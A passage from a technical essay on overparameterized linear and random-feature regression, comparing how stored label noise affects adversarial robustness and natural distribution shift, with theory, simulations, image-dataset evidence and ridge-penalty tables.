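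After many steps the component along e dominates, and Liang proves that the direction of x approaches e or −e exponentially fast. The input again determines only which of the two it approaches. The limit lies along e rather than θ̂ because the label moves with the input. Inputs with larger errors move further, much as in the worst case of order 2. In the worked example, almost all of the squared length of e lies on the low-variance directions, so the shift would move test inputs mostly along directions in which the training data barely varied.

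The theorem concerns direction only. It sets no budget, and the inputs grow without bound as the number of steps goes to infinity. It also requires x'e to be nonzero at the start, because otherwise the gradient is zero and the input never moves. This condition excludes one of Liang's motivating cases, in which the training inputs cover only a subspace and the model is exactly right on it. Errors from a finite training sample would normally make x'e nonzero.

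Once labeled, the shifted inputs that most harm the current fit are the best possible training set for the next one. Suppose a learner rescales them to unit length and takes one gradient step of size 1/2 on the squared error. Every input points along the error vector e or −e, so the step removes the whole error apart from noise. In Liang's limit, where the number of steps in the shift goes to infinity and then the number of examples does, the learner recovers the true weights exactly.

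For classification, Liang assumes labels that follow a logistic model, fitted weights perpendicular to the part of the true weights that they miss, a small step size, and a condition on the path of the inputs. The minimum-norm solution on a subspace satisfies the condition on the fitted weights. The inputs again converge to a single line, but this line is perpendicular to the true weights. On this line, each class has a true probability of one half, while the fitted model makes confident predictions.

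The difference comes from the loss. In regression, the label noise has the same variance everywhere, so the adversary can gain only by increasing the model's error. Logistic loss also rises where the labels are harder to predict, so the inputs would drift toward such regions even if the fitted weights were correct. In the shifted data, the two labels are equally likely at each input, and in the same limit, no fixed number of further gradient steps on that data moves the learner's weights in the direction of the true weights.

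## Does adding features or parameters help against both?

Hao and colleagues claim that extra parameters make a model more vulnerable to attack but lower its loss under a natural shift. They prove a theorem about natural shifts and cite Hao and Zhang for the claim about attacks. But the two papers vary different things, so the contrast needs checking.

### Width and ensembles under a natural shift

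A plain linear model has one weight per input, so adding parameters means adding inputs. The random-feature model of Hao and colleagues can gain parameters while its inputs stay the same. It computes m random features from p inputs, where m is the model's width, and training fits only the m weights on these features.

The theorem requires m ≥ p ≥ n⁴, with the logarithm of m much smaller than n. It also assumes that, for some choice of the m weights, the model comes close to the true function at every possible input. As before, s limits the strength of the shift. Write q for the share of the total input variance that lies in low-variance directions. The excess loss under the worst permitted shift is then at least a constant times

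σ²s(p/m + q),

and at most another constant times

s × (mean squared slope of the true function) + σ²s(p/m + 1 + q).

Widening the model from m = p to a very large m removes the p/m term and leaves q. In the first of the paper's two examples, q tends to 1, so the lower bound falls by about half. The bounds do not prove that the loss itself falls. The upper bound for a very wide model is below the lower bound for m = p only if the upper bound has the smaller constant, and Hao and colleagues do not specify either constant.

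A rough calculation supports their claim anyway. The fitted function is a weighted sum over the training examples,

a_1K(x, x_1) + … + a_nK(x, x_n),

where K(x, x_i) is the average, over the m random features, of the feature's value at x times its value at x_i. With infinitely many features, K is a fixed function of the two inputs. With finitely many, it has a sampling error, like any average of random draws. The sampling error in the slope of K is a combination of the random weight vectors, so it spreads evenly over all p input directions, including those in which the data barely vary.

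Suppose that nearly all of the total input variance l lies in low-variance directions, so that the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, and that m is much larger than n. Label noise then gives the fitted function a slope vector with a squared length of about

(nσ²/l) × (1.5p/m + 0.5).

The first term comes from sampling error, and the second would remain in an infinitely wide model. A displacement with variance d in every direction adds about d times this slope to the loss. The displacement in the proof has d = sl/n, so it adds about sσ²(1.5p/m + 0.5), which has the same form as the lower bound. The added loss falls from 2sσ² at m = p to about 0.7sσ² at m = 10p, and approaches 0.5sσ² as m grows further.

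Averaging the predictions of several models works the same way. If K models use the same training data but draw their own random weights, their sampling errors are independent, and averaging turns 1.5p/m into 1.5p/(Km). Ten models of width p therefore do about as well as one model of width 10p. Averaging leaves the second term unchanged because all the models fit the same noisy labels.

For ensembles, Hao and colleagues do prove an improvement. The loss of the ensemble is lower than the average loss of its members by at least a fraction proportional to

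(1 − 1/K) × σ²s(p/m) / [the upper bound above, without its constant].

The guaranteed improvement vanishes as p/m goes to zero, which matches the calculation showing that very wide models have almost no sampling error left to average away.

### A simulation with almost no noise

Hao and colleagues also ran simulations with 40 training examples and 40 input dimensions. In one version the first input direction had variance 1 and the others 0.25, and in another the variances decayed slowly. The true function was either linear or a smooth curve applied to a linear score. The label noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, and the shift added independent Gaussian noise with variance 4 to the inputs. The loss on shifted inputs, averaged over 500 repetitions, fell as the model got wider. Averaging two models reduced it further, but only marginally at large widths.

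These results agree with the theorem but hardly test it. With 40 examples, the condition p ≥ n⁴ requires at least 2,560,000 inputs. The theorem's lower bound also comes entirely from label noise, and the simulation has almost none. For the linear true function, the mean squared slope is 1 and the noise variance is 0.000025, so the signal term in the upper bound is 40,000 times sσ². The loss on shifted inputs must come mostly from a poor approximation of the true function, since the model learned it from 40 examples and then predicted at inputs several times as far from the origin. The simulation shows that width and averaging can reduce that kind of error, but not that they dilute stored noise.

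### Random features when everything grows together

The theory of Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, matches the simulation better. They calculate the exact limiting loss of random-feature regression as the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features grow in proportion. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian, the true function is linear with random weights, and the target has a different covariance matrix from the source but the same total variance.

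They call a shift hard if the ratio of target to source variance never rises as the source variance rises, so that the largest relative increases fall on the low-variance directions. Without a ridge penalty, and with more random features than examples, they prove that:

- both the bias and the variance on the target fall or stay constant as the model gets wider;
- so does the gap between the loss under a harder shift and the loss under an easier one;
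- as the width changes, the loss on the target is a straight-line function of the loss on the source, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones.

Greater width thus reduces the loss on a hard target at least as much as on the source. The same pattern appears in published accuracies of image classifiers that Tripuraneni and colleagues replotted. The slope was 1.37 for greyscale images, which they treat as a hard shift, and 0.95 for images on which human annotators largely agreed.

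Unlike the theorem of Hao and colleagues, these results cover the signal as well as the noise. But they exclude all independent displacements, which add variance, because the theory holds total variance fixed. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), a longer version of the paper, drops that restriction and finds that the bias can then rise with width over some range, but only if the features are nonlinear and the shift changes the overall scale of the inputs. The kind of shift that Hao and colleagues study meets both conditions.

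### The same model under attack

Hao and Zhang do not compare models of different widths. Their theorem for a linear model lets the number of examples grow. They hold the label fixed, whereas Hao and colleagues recompute it. Hao and Zhang's lower bound on the adversarial loss, a constant times nα²σ²/τ, depends on the number of inputs only through τ, the total variance in the low-variance directions. Their bound for wide two-layer networks does not contain the number of hidden units. They cite experiments in which larger networks were less robust, but their theorems do not explain this as an effect of width.

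The random-feature model allows the missing comparison. For a small budget α, an adversary moves the input along the slope of the fitted function and adds at least about α² times its squared length. Label noise therefore contributes about

α² × (nσ²/l) × (1.5p/m + 0.5)

to the adversarial loss. At a fixed number of examples, widening the model reduces this term by the same fraction as it reduces the noise term under a natural shift. The choice of label makes little difference when noise accounts for most of the slope. In this model, greater width helps against both.

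More data has the opposite effect. Hao and colleagues assume that l/n goes to zero when the largest eigenvalue stays bounded, so the adversarial term diverges at any fixed ratio of m to p. The loss under a natural shift stays constant because the permitted displacement shrinks. Its variance in each low-variance direction is sl/n, which exactly cancels the growth of nσ²/l. The adversary's budget doesn't shrink. One loss stays constant and the other diverges because the two budgets scale differently with n, so this difference is not evidence about the effect of width.

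### Adding features to a linear model

In a linear model, the effect of adding low-variance features depends on how much total variance they add. With N low-variance directions of equal variance v, R_k = N and τ = Nv. Splitting a fixed total variance among more directions reduces the effect of the stored noise on fresh samples but does not shorten the weights. Using ten times as many directions of the same variance raises τ tenfold, so it reduces that effect and also cuts the noise part of the weights' squared length tenfold.

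The same distinction applies to natural shifts. According to the variance bound of Mallinar and colleagues, the variance in the low-variance directions can grow by a factor of about R_k/n before the stored noise adds as much as σ² to the loss. This factor rises tenfold in both cases, but it is relative to the source variance. The absolute variance per direction at that point is (N/n) × v = τ/n, so splitting a fixed total variance among more directions gives no extra protection against a displacement of a given absolute size.

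The first column of the table is the earlier worked example with 100 training examples. The other two columns have 100,000 low-variance directions instead of 10,000. Every row except the last uses recomputed labels.

| | 10,000 directions, variance 0.0001 | 100,000 directions, variance 0.0001 | 100,000 directions, variance 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total low-variance variance τ | 1 | 10 | 1 |
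| Squared length of the fitted weights | 97 | 10 | 96 |
| Excess loss, no change to the inputs | 0.062 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| Low-variance directions have ten times the variance | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 in every direction | 1.0 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Adversary with a budget of 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 1.4 |

The new features help against the adversary exactly when they help against independent noise of fixed size. A proportional shift does less harm in both larger models.

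Even features of constant variance eventually stop helping. The built-in ridge penalty τ/n rises from 0.01 to 0.1 between the first two columns. Increasing the number of directions tenfold again, to a million, raises the penalty to 1 and roughly halves the weights on the signal. The excess loss on fresh samples then rises to 0.27 and the adversarial loss to 0.39. An explicit ridge penalty would have a similar effect without any new features.

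### Signal-carrying features and the scale of the inputs

The added features in the table carry no signal. Ribeiro and Schön study cases in which they do. If all p features have variance 1 and ‖θ‖ is fixed, the squared length of the minimum-norm interpolator is about

‖θ‖²n/p + σ²/(p/n − 1)

for p larger than n. It goes to zero as p grows, so the model becomes less sensitive to Euclidean attacks. Ribeiro and Schön confirmed this in simulations with 300 examples, ‖θ‖² = 2 and σ² = 1.

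This robustness comes with poor predictions on fresh samples. At p = 3,000, the squared length is about 0.31, but the excess loss on fresh samples is about 1.9, only slightly below the excess loss of 2 for a model that always predicts zero. Under an attack with a budget of 2, the loss including label noise is at least 4.2, compared with at least 11 at p = 600. The zero model's loss would be 3 under any attack, which is lower than either.

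Dividing every input by √p keeps the total variance at 1 as features are added. The predictions do not change, but the squared length of the weights becomes p times as large, and the part due to noise levels off at nσ² (nσ²/τ with τ = 1) instead of vanishing. The adversarial loss also changes, because a fixed budget is now larger relative to the inputs. Any claim about whether more features improve robustness must therefore specify how the budget scales.

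More features can improve both accuracy and robustness in a more favorable model, where the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables that determine the label. Each new feature adds information, so the loss on fresh samples falls as p grows. Ribeiro and Schön simulated this model with 20 hidden variables, 200 examples and an attack budget of 0.1. The loss under Euclidean attacks also fell steadily once p exceeded n, and it ended up lower than when p was below n. This held even when the inputs were divided by √p.

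The same features can make a model fragile if the adversary's budget limits the change to each feature separately. The damage then depends on the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose each of p features equals y/√p plus independent noise of variance 1/p, where the label y has variance 1. A model with all weights equal to 1/√p predicts y with a mean squared error of only 1/p. Its weights have Euclidean length 1, so a Euclidean attack of size α adds about α² to the error, however many features there are. But the absolute weights sum to √p, so an adversary who can change every feature by α adds at least α²p. With 10,000 features and α = 0.01, the mean squared error rises from 0.0001 to more than 1.

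In the hidden-variable simulation, the loss under such an attack grew linearly with p when the inputs were divided by √p, which keeps their length about constant. It stayed roughly constant when the divisor was √(log p), which instead keeps the largest feature at about the same size. Ribeiro and Schön point out that influential examples of fragility in high dimension combine a budget per feature with features that shrink as their number grows. Each new feature then gives the adversary another coordinate to change, and the change allowed in every coordinate grows relative to the data.

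### The law of robustness

A separate line of work appears to say that overparameterization is good for robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model with P parameters that fits noisy labels must have, somewhere, a slope of at least about

√(np/P),

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Fitting noisy labels here means having a training error below the noise level by some margin ε. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with slope at most L is close to its mean at most inputs, typically within about L/√p. Gaussian inputs with variance 1/p in each of p directions are an example.

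The proof is a counting argument. A single function with slope at most L, chosen before seeing the data, matches the label noise well enough with probability at most about exp(−ε²np/L²), ignoring constants. A model with P parameters can represent roughly exp(P) noticeably different functions, ignoring a logarithmic factor. One of them is therefore likely to match the noise only if P is at least about ε²np/L², and solving for L gives the law.

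Hao and Zhang say their theorem disproves a conjecture naturally suggested by the law, that overparameterization with benign overfitting also improves robustness. They add that the work behind the law does not conclusively show that extra parameters are effective. Both points are fair, but neither contradicts the law, because the law gives only a minimum slope. It does not guarantee that a model with many parameters reaches that minimum, or that the minimum-norm rule finds such a fit.

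The law predicts that weights grow with n even in a linear model. Such a model has P = p, so its minimum slope is of order √n however many features it has. When the inputs have total variance 1, the minimum-norm interpolator has weights of length about σ√n, which grows at the same rate. A linear model can have far more weights than examples and still have too few for a smooth fit, which requires P of order np.

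Adding random features achieves only part of the reduction in slope that the law allows. With l = 1 and P = m, the squared slope calculated above is about nσ²(1.5p/m + 0.5). The first term falls with the width m at the rate the law allows, but the second stays constant, so beyond a width of a few times p the model is much steeper than the law requires.

The law's constants also limit what it implies about any particular model. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the original bound with a factor of ε/512 in front of the square root. Even at the largest allowed value, ε = 1, the bound exceeds a slope of 1 only if np is more than about 260,000 times P, ignoring the logarithmic factor and a constant for the input distribution. The 2026 paper recovers the same rate and extends the law to log-concave inputs, more general mixtures, models with several outputs, and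 dependent data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) had already relaxed the assumptions on the inputs. These extensions make the lower bound apply to more cases, but a lower bound on slope cannot show that a wider model is robust.

### Width after adversarial training

The law applies only to models that fit the noise, and a robust model need not fit it. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) make this objection in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, pointing out that a model with fewer parameters than examples may have a small slope without fitting the training labels.

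The limiting loss of random-feature regression under Euclidean attacks has been calculated exactly for models trained on worst-case perturbed inputs. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the true function is linear with ‖θ‖ = 1, and the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features grow in proportion. Simulations with 100 input dimensions and 300 examples closely matched the theory.

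Increasing the width often raised the adversarial loss. With three examples per input, no label noise and budgets up to 0.5, the loss was lowest at a finite width above the number of examples, then rose. With a budget of 0.1 and at least 100 examples per input, the adversarial loss rose with width over the entire range in one of the plotted noise settings.

This is consistent with the calculation for the minimum-norm interpolator. That calculation compares models that all fit the noise exactly, whereas Hassani and Javanmard include narrow models that average it out. They also use adversarial training, which changes the estimator. Finally, their inputs have equal variance in every direction, so there is no tail of low-variance directions in which the estimator can fit noise harmlessly.

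Because the label stays fixed when the input is perturbed, even the true weights can have a higher adversarial loss than a model that always predicts zero. With a budget of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the true weights have a loss of about 2.6, compared with 1.5 for the zero model. Hassani and Javanmard find it somewhat surprising that, for budgets of 1 or more, the trained model does worse than the zero model at every width. At such budgets, a wider model can have a higher adversarial loss because it has learned more of the true function.

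## What happens with real data?

Neither a theorem nor ordinary test loss can determine how much variance real shifts add along the directions in which the training data barely varied. In the two-feature model, the estimators with fitted weights (1, 3) and (0.97, 0) have the same excess loss on fresh samples, 0.0009. If the variance of the second feature then rises from 0.0001 to 1, the excess loss of the first estimator rises to 9, while that of the second stays at 0.0009. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 also makes the losses differ, raising the first to 0.105 and the second to 0.001 when the label is recomputed. A shift that multiplies both variances by the same factor keeps the two losses equal.

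Researchers can look for harmful shifts directly by comparing covariance matrices before and after a change. They can also look indirectly by checking whether models with equal ordinary loss before the change still have equal loss after it.

### Blurred and noisy photographs

In 2024, Mallinar and colleagues fitted the minimum-norm interpolator to the dog and truck images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They coded the two classes as 0 and 1 and used the 3,072 pixel values of each image as features. The training sets had 500, 1,000 or 2,000 images, few enough for an exact fit. The test images came from the same two classes, with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise added at five strengths.

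Blurring lowered the eigenvalues of the images' covariance matrix, and the interpolator made fewer errors on blurred images than on unaltered ones. Noise raised the small eigenvalues, and the interpolator made more errors. At the middle strength, with no wrong labels in the training set, the excess error rates were:

| Training images | Blurred test images | Noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25% | 31% |
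| 2,000 | 30% | 47% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so almost nothing the interpolator learned from 2,000 images was still useful under the noise. Training on more data made the interpolator worse, as the earlier theory would suggest. The built-in ridge penalty is τ/n, so using four times as many examples cuts it to roughly a quarter and makes the weight vector longer. The labels were correct here, but no weighted sum of pixels separates dogs from trucks perfectly, and the interpolator has to fit the remaining error just as it fits label noise.

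These eigenvalue comparisons are easier to interpret than most. White noise adds the same variance in every direction and does not change the eigenvectors. Blur mainly removes fine detail, which accounts for most of the low-variance directions in photographs.

With the noise test, one can also estimate from natural-looking data how much an attack would raise a fitted linear model's squared loss. Because a noisy photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog", white noise of variance v adds v‖θ̂‖² to the loss. The adversary's displacement along θ̂ adds α²‖θ̂‖², so both increases are proportional to ‖θ̂‖². Mallinar and colleagues report error rates rather than squared losses, so their figures don't give the length of the weight vector.

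The models failed even when they did not fit the training data exactly. With more than 3,072 training images, least squares no longer fits exactly, and additional data lowered the error on altered images, but noise still reduced the models' accuracy to near chance. The least-squares weights (1, 3) in the two-feature model have the same weakness, although they were fitted to far more examples than features.

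Applying both filters to the same images lowered the variance in the high-variance directions and raised it in the others. In theory, such a shift helps under severe overparameterization and harms under mild overparameterization, and both outcomes occurred in the experiments. The main text gives 500 images as the mild case and 2,000 as the severe one, apparently by mistake, because the paper's definition and appendix both treat fewer examples as more severe. If so, the mixed shift lowered the error with 500 training images and raised it with 2,000. In the mild case, it raised the error even when the blur was applied second and left only a little noise in the low-variance directions.

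The reverse shift had the opposite effect. Mallinar and colleagues also added noise to the 200 highest-variance directions of the blurred images, raising their total variance above that of the originals. In the mild case the error still fell, so total variance alone is a poor predictor of harm.

The agreement is encouraging because the experiment breaks two assumptions of the theory, that the labeling rule is linear and that the shift preserves the eigenvectors exactly. But the agreement doesn't extend to ordinary image classifiers. Mallinar and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11.7 million parameters, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images after randomizing between 10% and 90% of the labels. Once the network fitted these labels, both blur and noise raised its error, noise more than blur. The researchers attribute the mismatch with the theory to the input dimension,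 which is far below the number of examples. In their simulations with 200 examples, three-layer networks followed the linear theory with 2,000 input dimensions but not with 20, whether the hidden layers had 512 or 2,048 units.

### Did the directions move?

Blur and noise are artificial, so for a more natural change Hao and colleagues used DomainNet, which contains photographs, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick drawings from an online game. They passed the images through a pretrained ResNet-18, computed the covariance matrix of the features in each domain, and sorted its eigenvalues. They then divided each eigenvalue by the photograph eigenvalue of the same rank. The ratios differed markedly from 1 in all four other domains, most visibly for several of the large eigenvalues. Hao and colleagues take this as support for their assumption about the size of natural shifts.

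The DomainNet measurement is weak support because sorting the eigenvalues discards their directions. Suppose the two features in the earlier example exchange variances, so that the first has variance 0.0001 and the second has variance 1. Every ratio of sorted eigenvalues is then exactly 1, yet the excess loss of the weights (1, 3) rises from 0.0009 to 9. The relevant comparison is between the variances of the new features and the photographs along each eigenvector of the photographs' covariance matrix. The DomainNet measurement doesn't include this comparison.

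The ratios could at least rule out an independent displacement, under which the new covariance matrix equals Σ plus the covariance of δ. Adding a covariance matrix can't lower any sorted eigenvalue, so a ratio clearly below 1 at any rank would contradict this model. Hao and colleagues measured only covariances in this experiment, so their results don't link the changes in eigenvalues to any change in loss.

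LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, compared the directions of feature variance in two photo collections, COCO and VOC. They studied networks trained on COCO to draw boxes around people and tested on VOC. For one network, YOLOv5, they took the 512 features that feed its final layer. The 100 highest-variance directions held about 96% of the variance in each collection.

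LeJeune and colleagues compared the two sets of 100 directions using a similarity score that is 1 when the two subspaces coincide. The score was 0.855. Its square, about 0.73, is the average share of squared length that a vector in one subspace keeps when projected onto the other. The share would be about 0.2 for two random subspaces of that size, so the overlap is substantial. Still, about a quarter of the squared length falls outside, in directions that together hold only 4% of COCO's variance.

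It is hard to tell how much that matters. The score counts all 100 directions equally, but the first few hold far more variance than the last, so the share of VOC's variance that falls outside may be well below a quarter. On the other hand, the features came only from people whom every tested network detected, which leaves out the cases where the shift did the most damage.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

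The indirect approach compares many models on the same pair of test sets. In an early example, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) took more than 100 systems built to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested them on new questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 100, fell by 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points respectively, but a straight line still described the relation between old and new scores well. The line accounted for 97% of the variation in the new scores (R² = 0.97) for newspaper articles and about 90% for the other two.

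Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to images in *Accuracy on the Line*, with about 100,000 evaluations and more than 3,000 trained models, including deep networks, nearest neighbors, random forests and linear classifiers on raw pixels. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on changed ones. They first transformed both accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that a line can fit over a wide range.

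| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also a later collection made in the same way | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes drawn from other sources (CINIC-10) | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
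| CIFAR-10 | test images with noise that has the images' own covariance | 0.93 |
| Photographs from wildlife cameras | photographs from other cameras | 0.88 with pretraining, 0.54 without |
| CIFAR-10 | test images with white noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides | slides from another hospital | 0.40 |

In the first five rows, ordinary accuracy differs from accuracy after the shift but predicts it very well. The results for linear classifiers also suggest that the shift did not add much variance along low-variance directions. Miller and colleagues trained ridge classifiers on pixels, with penalties from 10⁻⁶ to 10¹⁰ and as few as 1,000 images. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the smallest penalties and training sets give fits close to minimum-norm interpolation. A ridge penalty acts first on the weights of low-variance directions. If the new images had varied much more along those directions,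 the lightly penalized classifiers should have dropped below the line relating the two accuracies. Instead, changing the penalty or the amount of data moved the classifiers along that line.

So the new CIFAR-10.2 images probably add little relative variance in directions where the original images had little. This is an inference from accuracies, since no one measured the covariances in that experiment. A high R² over a wide range of accuracies can also hide modest differences between models with nearly equal accuracy.

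### Why white noise breaks the line

Miller and colleagues explain the poor fit for white noise with a linear classifier. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the inputs in each are Gaussian with covariance Σ, and the class means are μ and −μ. A classifier with weights θ̂ then has an accuracy whose transformed value is

θ̂'μ / √(θ̂'Σθ̂).

White noise of variance v turns θ̂'Σθ̂ into θ̂'Σθ̂ + v‖θ̂‖². The transformed accuracy therefore falls by a factor of

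√(1 + v‖θ̂‖²/θ̂'Σθ̂).

All classifiers stay on one line through the origin only if this factor is the same for all of them, which requires equal variance in every direction. If the variances differ, two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can have weights of very different length, and the one with longer weights loses more accuracy. Noise whose covariance is a multiple of Σ multiplies every classifier's value by the same factor.

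In the two-feature example, suppose Σ has variances 1 and 0.0001 and μ is (1, 0). Classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 3) are then both right about 84% of the time. White noise of variance 0.1 in each feature lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 83% and the second's to 76%. Noise with the same total variance but a covariance proportional to Σ lowers both to 82%.

Miller and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, at a similar overall magnitude. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is still below the values for the newly collected images. It is striking that a property derived for linear classifiers mattered here, since most of the models were nonlinear networks.

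The tissue slides show that a natural change in the data can make models' accuracies vary as widely as artificial white noise does. The task was to detect tumors in slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and the hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs barely changed the fit.

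Training on images with randomly altered colors, chosen to imitate the differences between hospitals, raised R² to 0.77 and considerably improved average accuracy. In the linear theory, the altered colors add variance to the training data along directions in which the new hospital differs, which helps determine the weights there. This explanation is plausible, but Miller and colleagues didn't measure covariances on the slides, and they suggest another possible cause of the imprecise line. The test images come from only ten slides, so many are near-copies of each other. When the researchers built CIFAR-10 test sets from altered versions of a few original images, the line became much less precise.

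On the wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, tended to lie above the line for those fine-tuned without it. That is, they scored higher on new cameras than that line would predict from their ordinary score. The networks with the best scores on both test sets, however, used no weight decay.

### Random and chosen directions

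Miller and colleagues also prove that a line must appear under one kind of shift. The inputs in each class have variance σ² in every one of d directions. The shift multiplies the class mean μ by a constant a, adds a vector of length b in a random direction u, and multiplies the standard deviation by c. The transformed accuracy after the shift is

(a/c) × [transformed accuracy before] + (b/(cσ)) × u'θ̂/‖θ̂‖.

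The first term gives a line of slope a/c. The second measures how closely the random direction aligns with the fitted weights. Close alignment is rare in high dimensions, so with 95% probability the deviation from the line is at most about 2.7b/(cσ√d).

If someone chooses u after seeing θ̂, the agreement can be complete, and the deviation no longer shrinks with d. Miller and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 dimensions, where a random unit vector typically has a component of about 0.003 along the fitted weights. They replaced the random vector with one of length 0.03 that pointed against the weights of one trained classifier. Although this vector was much shorter, its component along those weights was about ten times as large. The line broke down, most of all for the targeted classifier, so ordinary accuracy no longer predicted accuracy after the shift.

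This setting is simpler than the ones that cause problems in practice because it assumes equal variance in every direction. That assumption rules out low-variance directions, and under it even white noise preserves the line. The shift also moves the two classes in opposite directions, so it is not a pure covariate shift, and the best linear classifier has different weights for the new data than for the old.

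### When linear estimators stay on the line

LeJeune and colleagues ask the same question for regression. In their object-detection experiment, the 13 networks tested did worse on VOC than on COCO, but their squared errors on the two datasets were roughly linearly related. To explain such linear relationships, they analyze ridge-penalized linear models as the number of examples and the number of features grow in proportion. In the simplest version, the training inputs have equal variance in every direction of some subspace and none outside it, the true weights are random, and the target covariance has the same eigenvectors as the training covariance.

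The error of the fitted weights then has two parts. One comes from shrinkage, which leaves each weight at the same fraction of its true value; call its mean square s. The other is random error, with mean square w. Ordinary excess loss is proportional to s + w. On the target, the same directions contribute in proportion to

Bs + Aw,

where A is the average target variance over the directions seen in training, and B is the same average with each direction weighted by its squared true weight. Directions that were absent from training add a constant, because every estimator of this kind gives them a weight of zero.

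If A = B, the target loss is a straight-line function of the ordinary loss, and the line is the same for every penalty, sample size and level of label noise, and for other convex training losses. If A and B differ, the ordinary loss alone does not determine the target loss. For example, if A = 2 and B = 1, two estimators can have the same ordinary loss when one's error is all shrinkage and the other's is all noise. Apart from the constant, the first then has half the target loss of the second.

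The condition fails when a shift adds variance mainly along directions that matter little for the label. Stored noise makes this an important case, because an interpolator's random error lies mostly in low-variance directions and its shrinkage error mostly elsewhere. The weights (1, 3) and (0.97, 0) are an extreme example, one with only noise error and the other with only shrinkage. (They fall outside the simplest version of the theorem, which has no low-variance directions, but LeJeune and colleagues also prove a version for unequal variances.)

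Error rates in classification are more forgiving. Equal shrinkage of all weights doesn't affect them, so only the ratio of random error to signal matters. If R is the ordinary error rate, measured against noiseless labels, and R_T is the error rate on the target, the result without any new directions is

tan²(πR_T) = (A/B) tan²(πR).

With A/B = 4, an ordinary error rate of 10% becomes about 18%. The relation holds whether or not A equals B, and it is linear on a scale close to the one Miller and colleagues used. This may partly explain why lines are so common for image classifiers.

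The choice of measure therefore matters when ordinary data are used to predict how models will perform on shifted data. In simulations by LeJeune and colleagues, models' error rates on ordinary and shifted data rose and fell together, but their logistic and hinge losses, two common training losses for classifiers, did not. So a developer who picks the model with the lowest logistic loss on ordinary data may pick the wrong one for shifted data.

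A test on real digits gave the prediction moderate support. As seven networks learned to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, LeJeune and colleagues tested them on ARDIS, a harder one. The predicted curve fitted six of the seven well, but the test was not demanding, because each network needed its own curve with two adjustable constants. The curves can differ because different networks compute different features, and a shift that is mild in one set may be severe in another.

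### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear estimator fitted to the internal activations of a frozen, trained network. The formula e'Σ_T e applies to it directly, with Σ_T computed from the activations after the shift. A probe can therefore fail when a change in the input, even one that looks small, makes the activations vary along directions that were nearly constant in the data used to fit the probe.

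In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested probes on two CLIP models, which had learned to match images with captions from 400 million pairs on the web. They fit the probes by ordinary least squares from the last layer of activations to the class labels. On the newly collected versions of CIFAR-10, the probes' accuracy was above the line for models trained only on CIFAR-10, especially for the probe on the stronger network. On satellite images, their accuracy was not clearly above the line. Miller and colleagues suggest that web photographs contain many objects like those in CIFAR-10 but few scenes like those in satellite images.

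This would make a probe's robustness depend on the underlying network's training data as well as on how the probe was fitted. But the evidence comes from two image models and may not carry over to probes on current language models, where a change of topic or style may alter the activations differently.

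## Can one estimator resist both?

An overfitted linear model is vulnerable to adversarial attacks and natural shifts mostly because it has fit label noise along low-variance directions. A method that shrinks the weights along those directions should therefore help with both, but it could also suppress signal.

### A ridge penalty

Let P be a ridge penalty added to the diagonal of XX', so that the fitted weights are X'(XX' + PI)⁻¹y. The low-variance directions already act like a penalty of τ, their total variance, which makes the combined penalty about τ + P. The stored noise then has a squared length of about

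nσ²τ/(τ + P)².

The penalty reduces this by a factor of (1 + P/τ)². It reduces the part of the excess loss due to stored noise by the same factor, with or without a natural shift. But it also shrinks the weights on the high-variance directions.

The table uses the earlier worked example with 100 training examples, in which five directions of variance 1 carry all the signal and 10,000 low-variance directions carry none. The adversary has a budget of 0.1, and the label stays fixed. The last column gives results for principal component regression on five directions.

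| | P = 0 | P = 10 | P = 100 | Five components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the fitted weights | 97 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Excess loss, no change to the inputs | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.27 | 0.052 |
| Low-variance directions raised to variance 1 | 96 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.063 |
| Adversary | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

A penalty of 10 improves every row of the table, including the loss on fresh samples. It removes nearly all of the 0.01 that the stored noise added to that loss, and adds only about 0.001 by shrinking the high-variance weights. A penalty of 100 is too large because it halves the weights that carry the signal.

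### When ridge regression faces a trade-off

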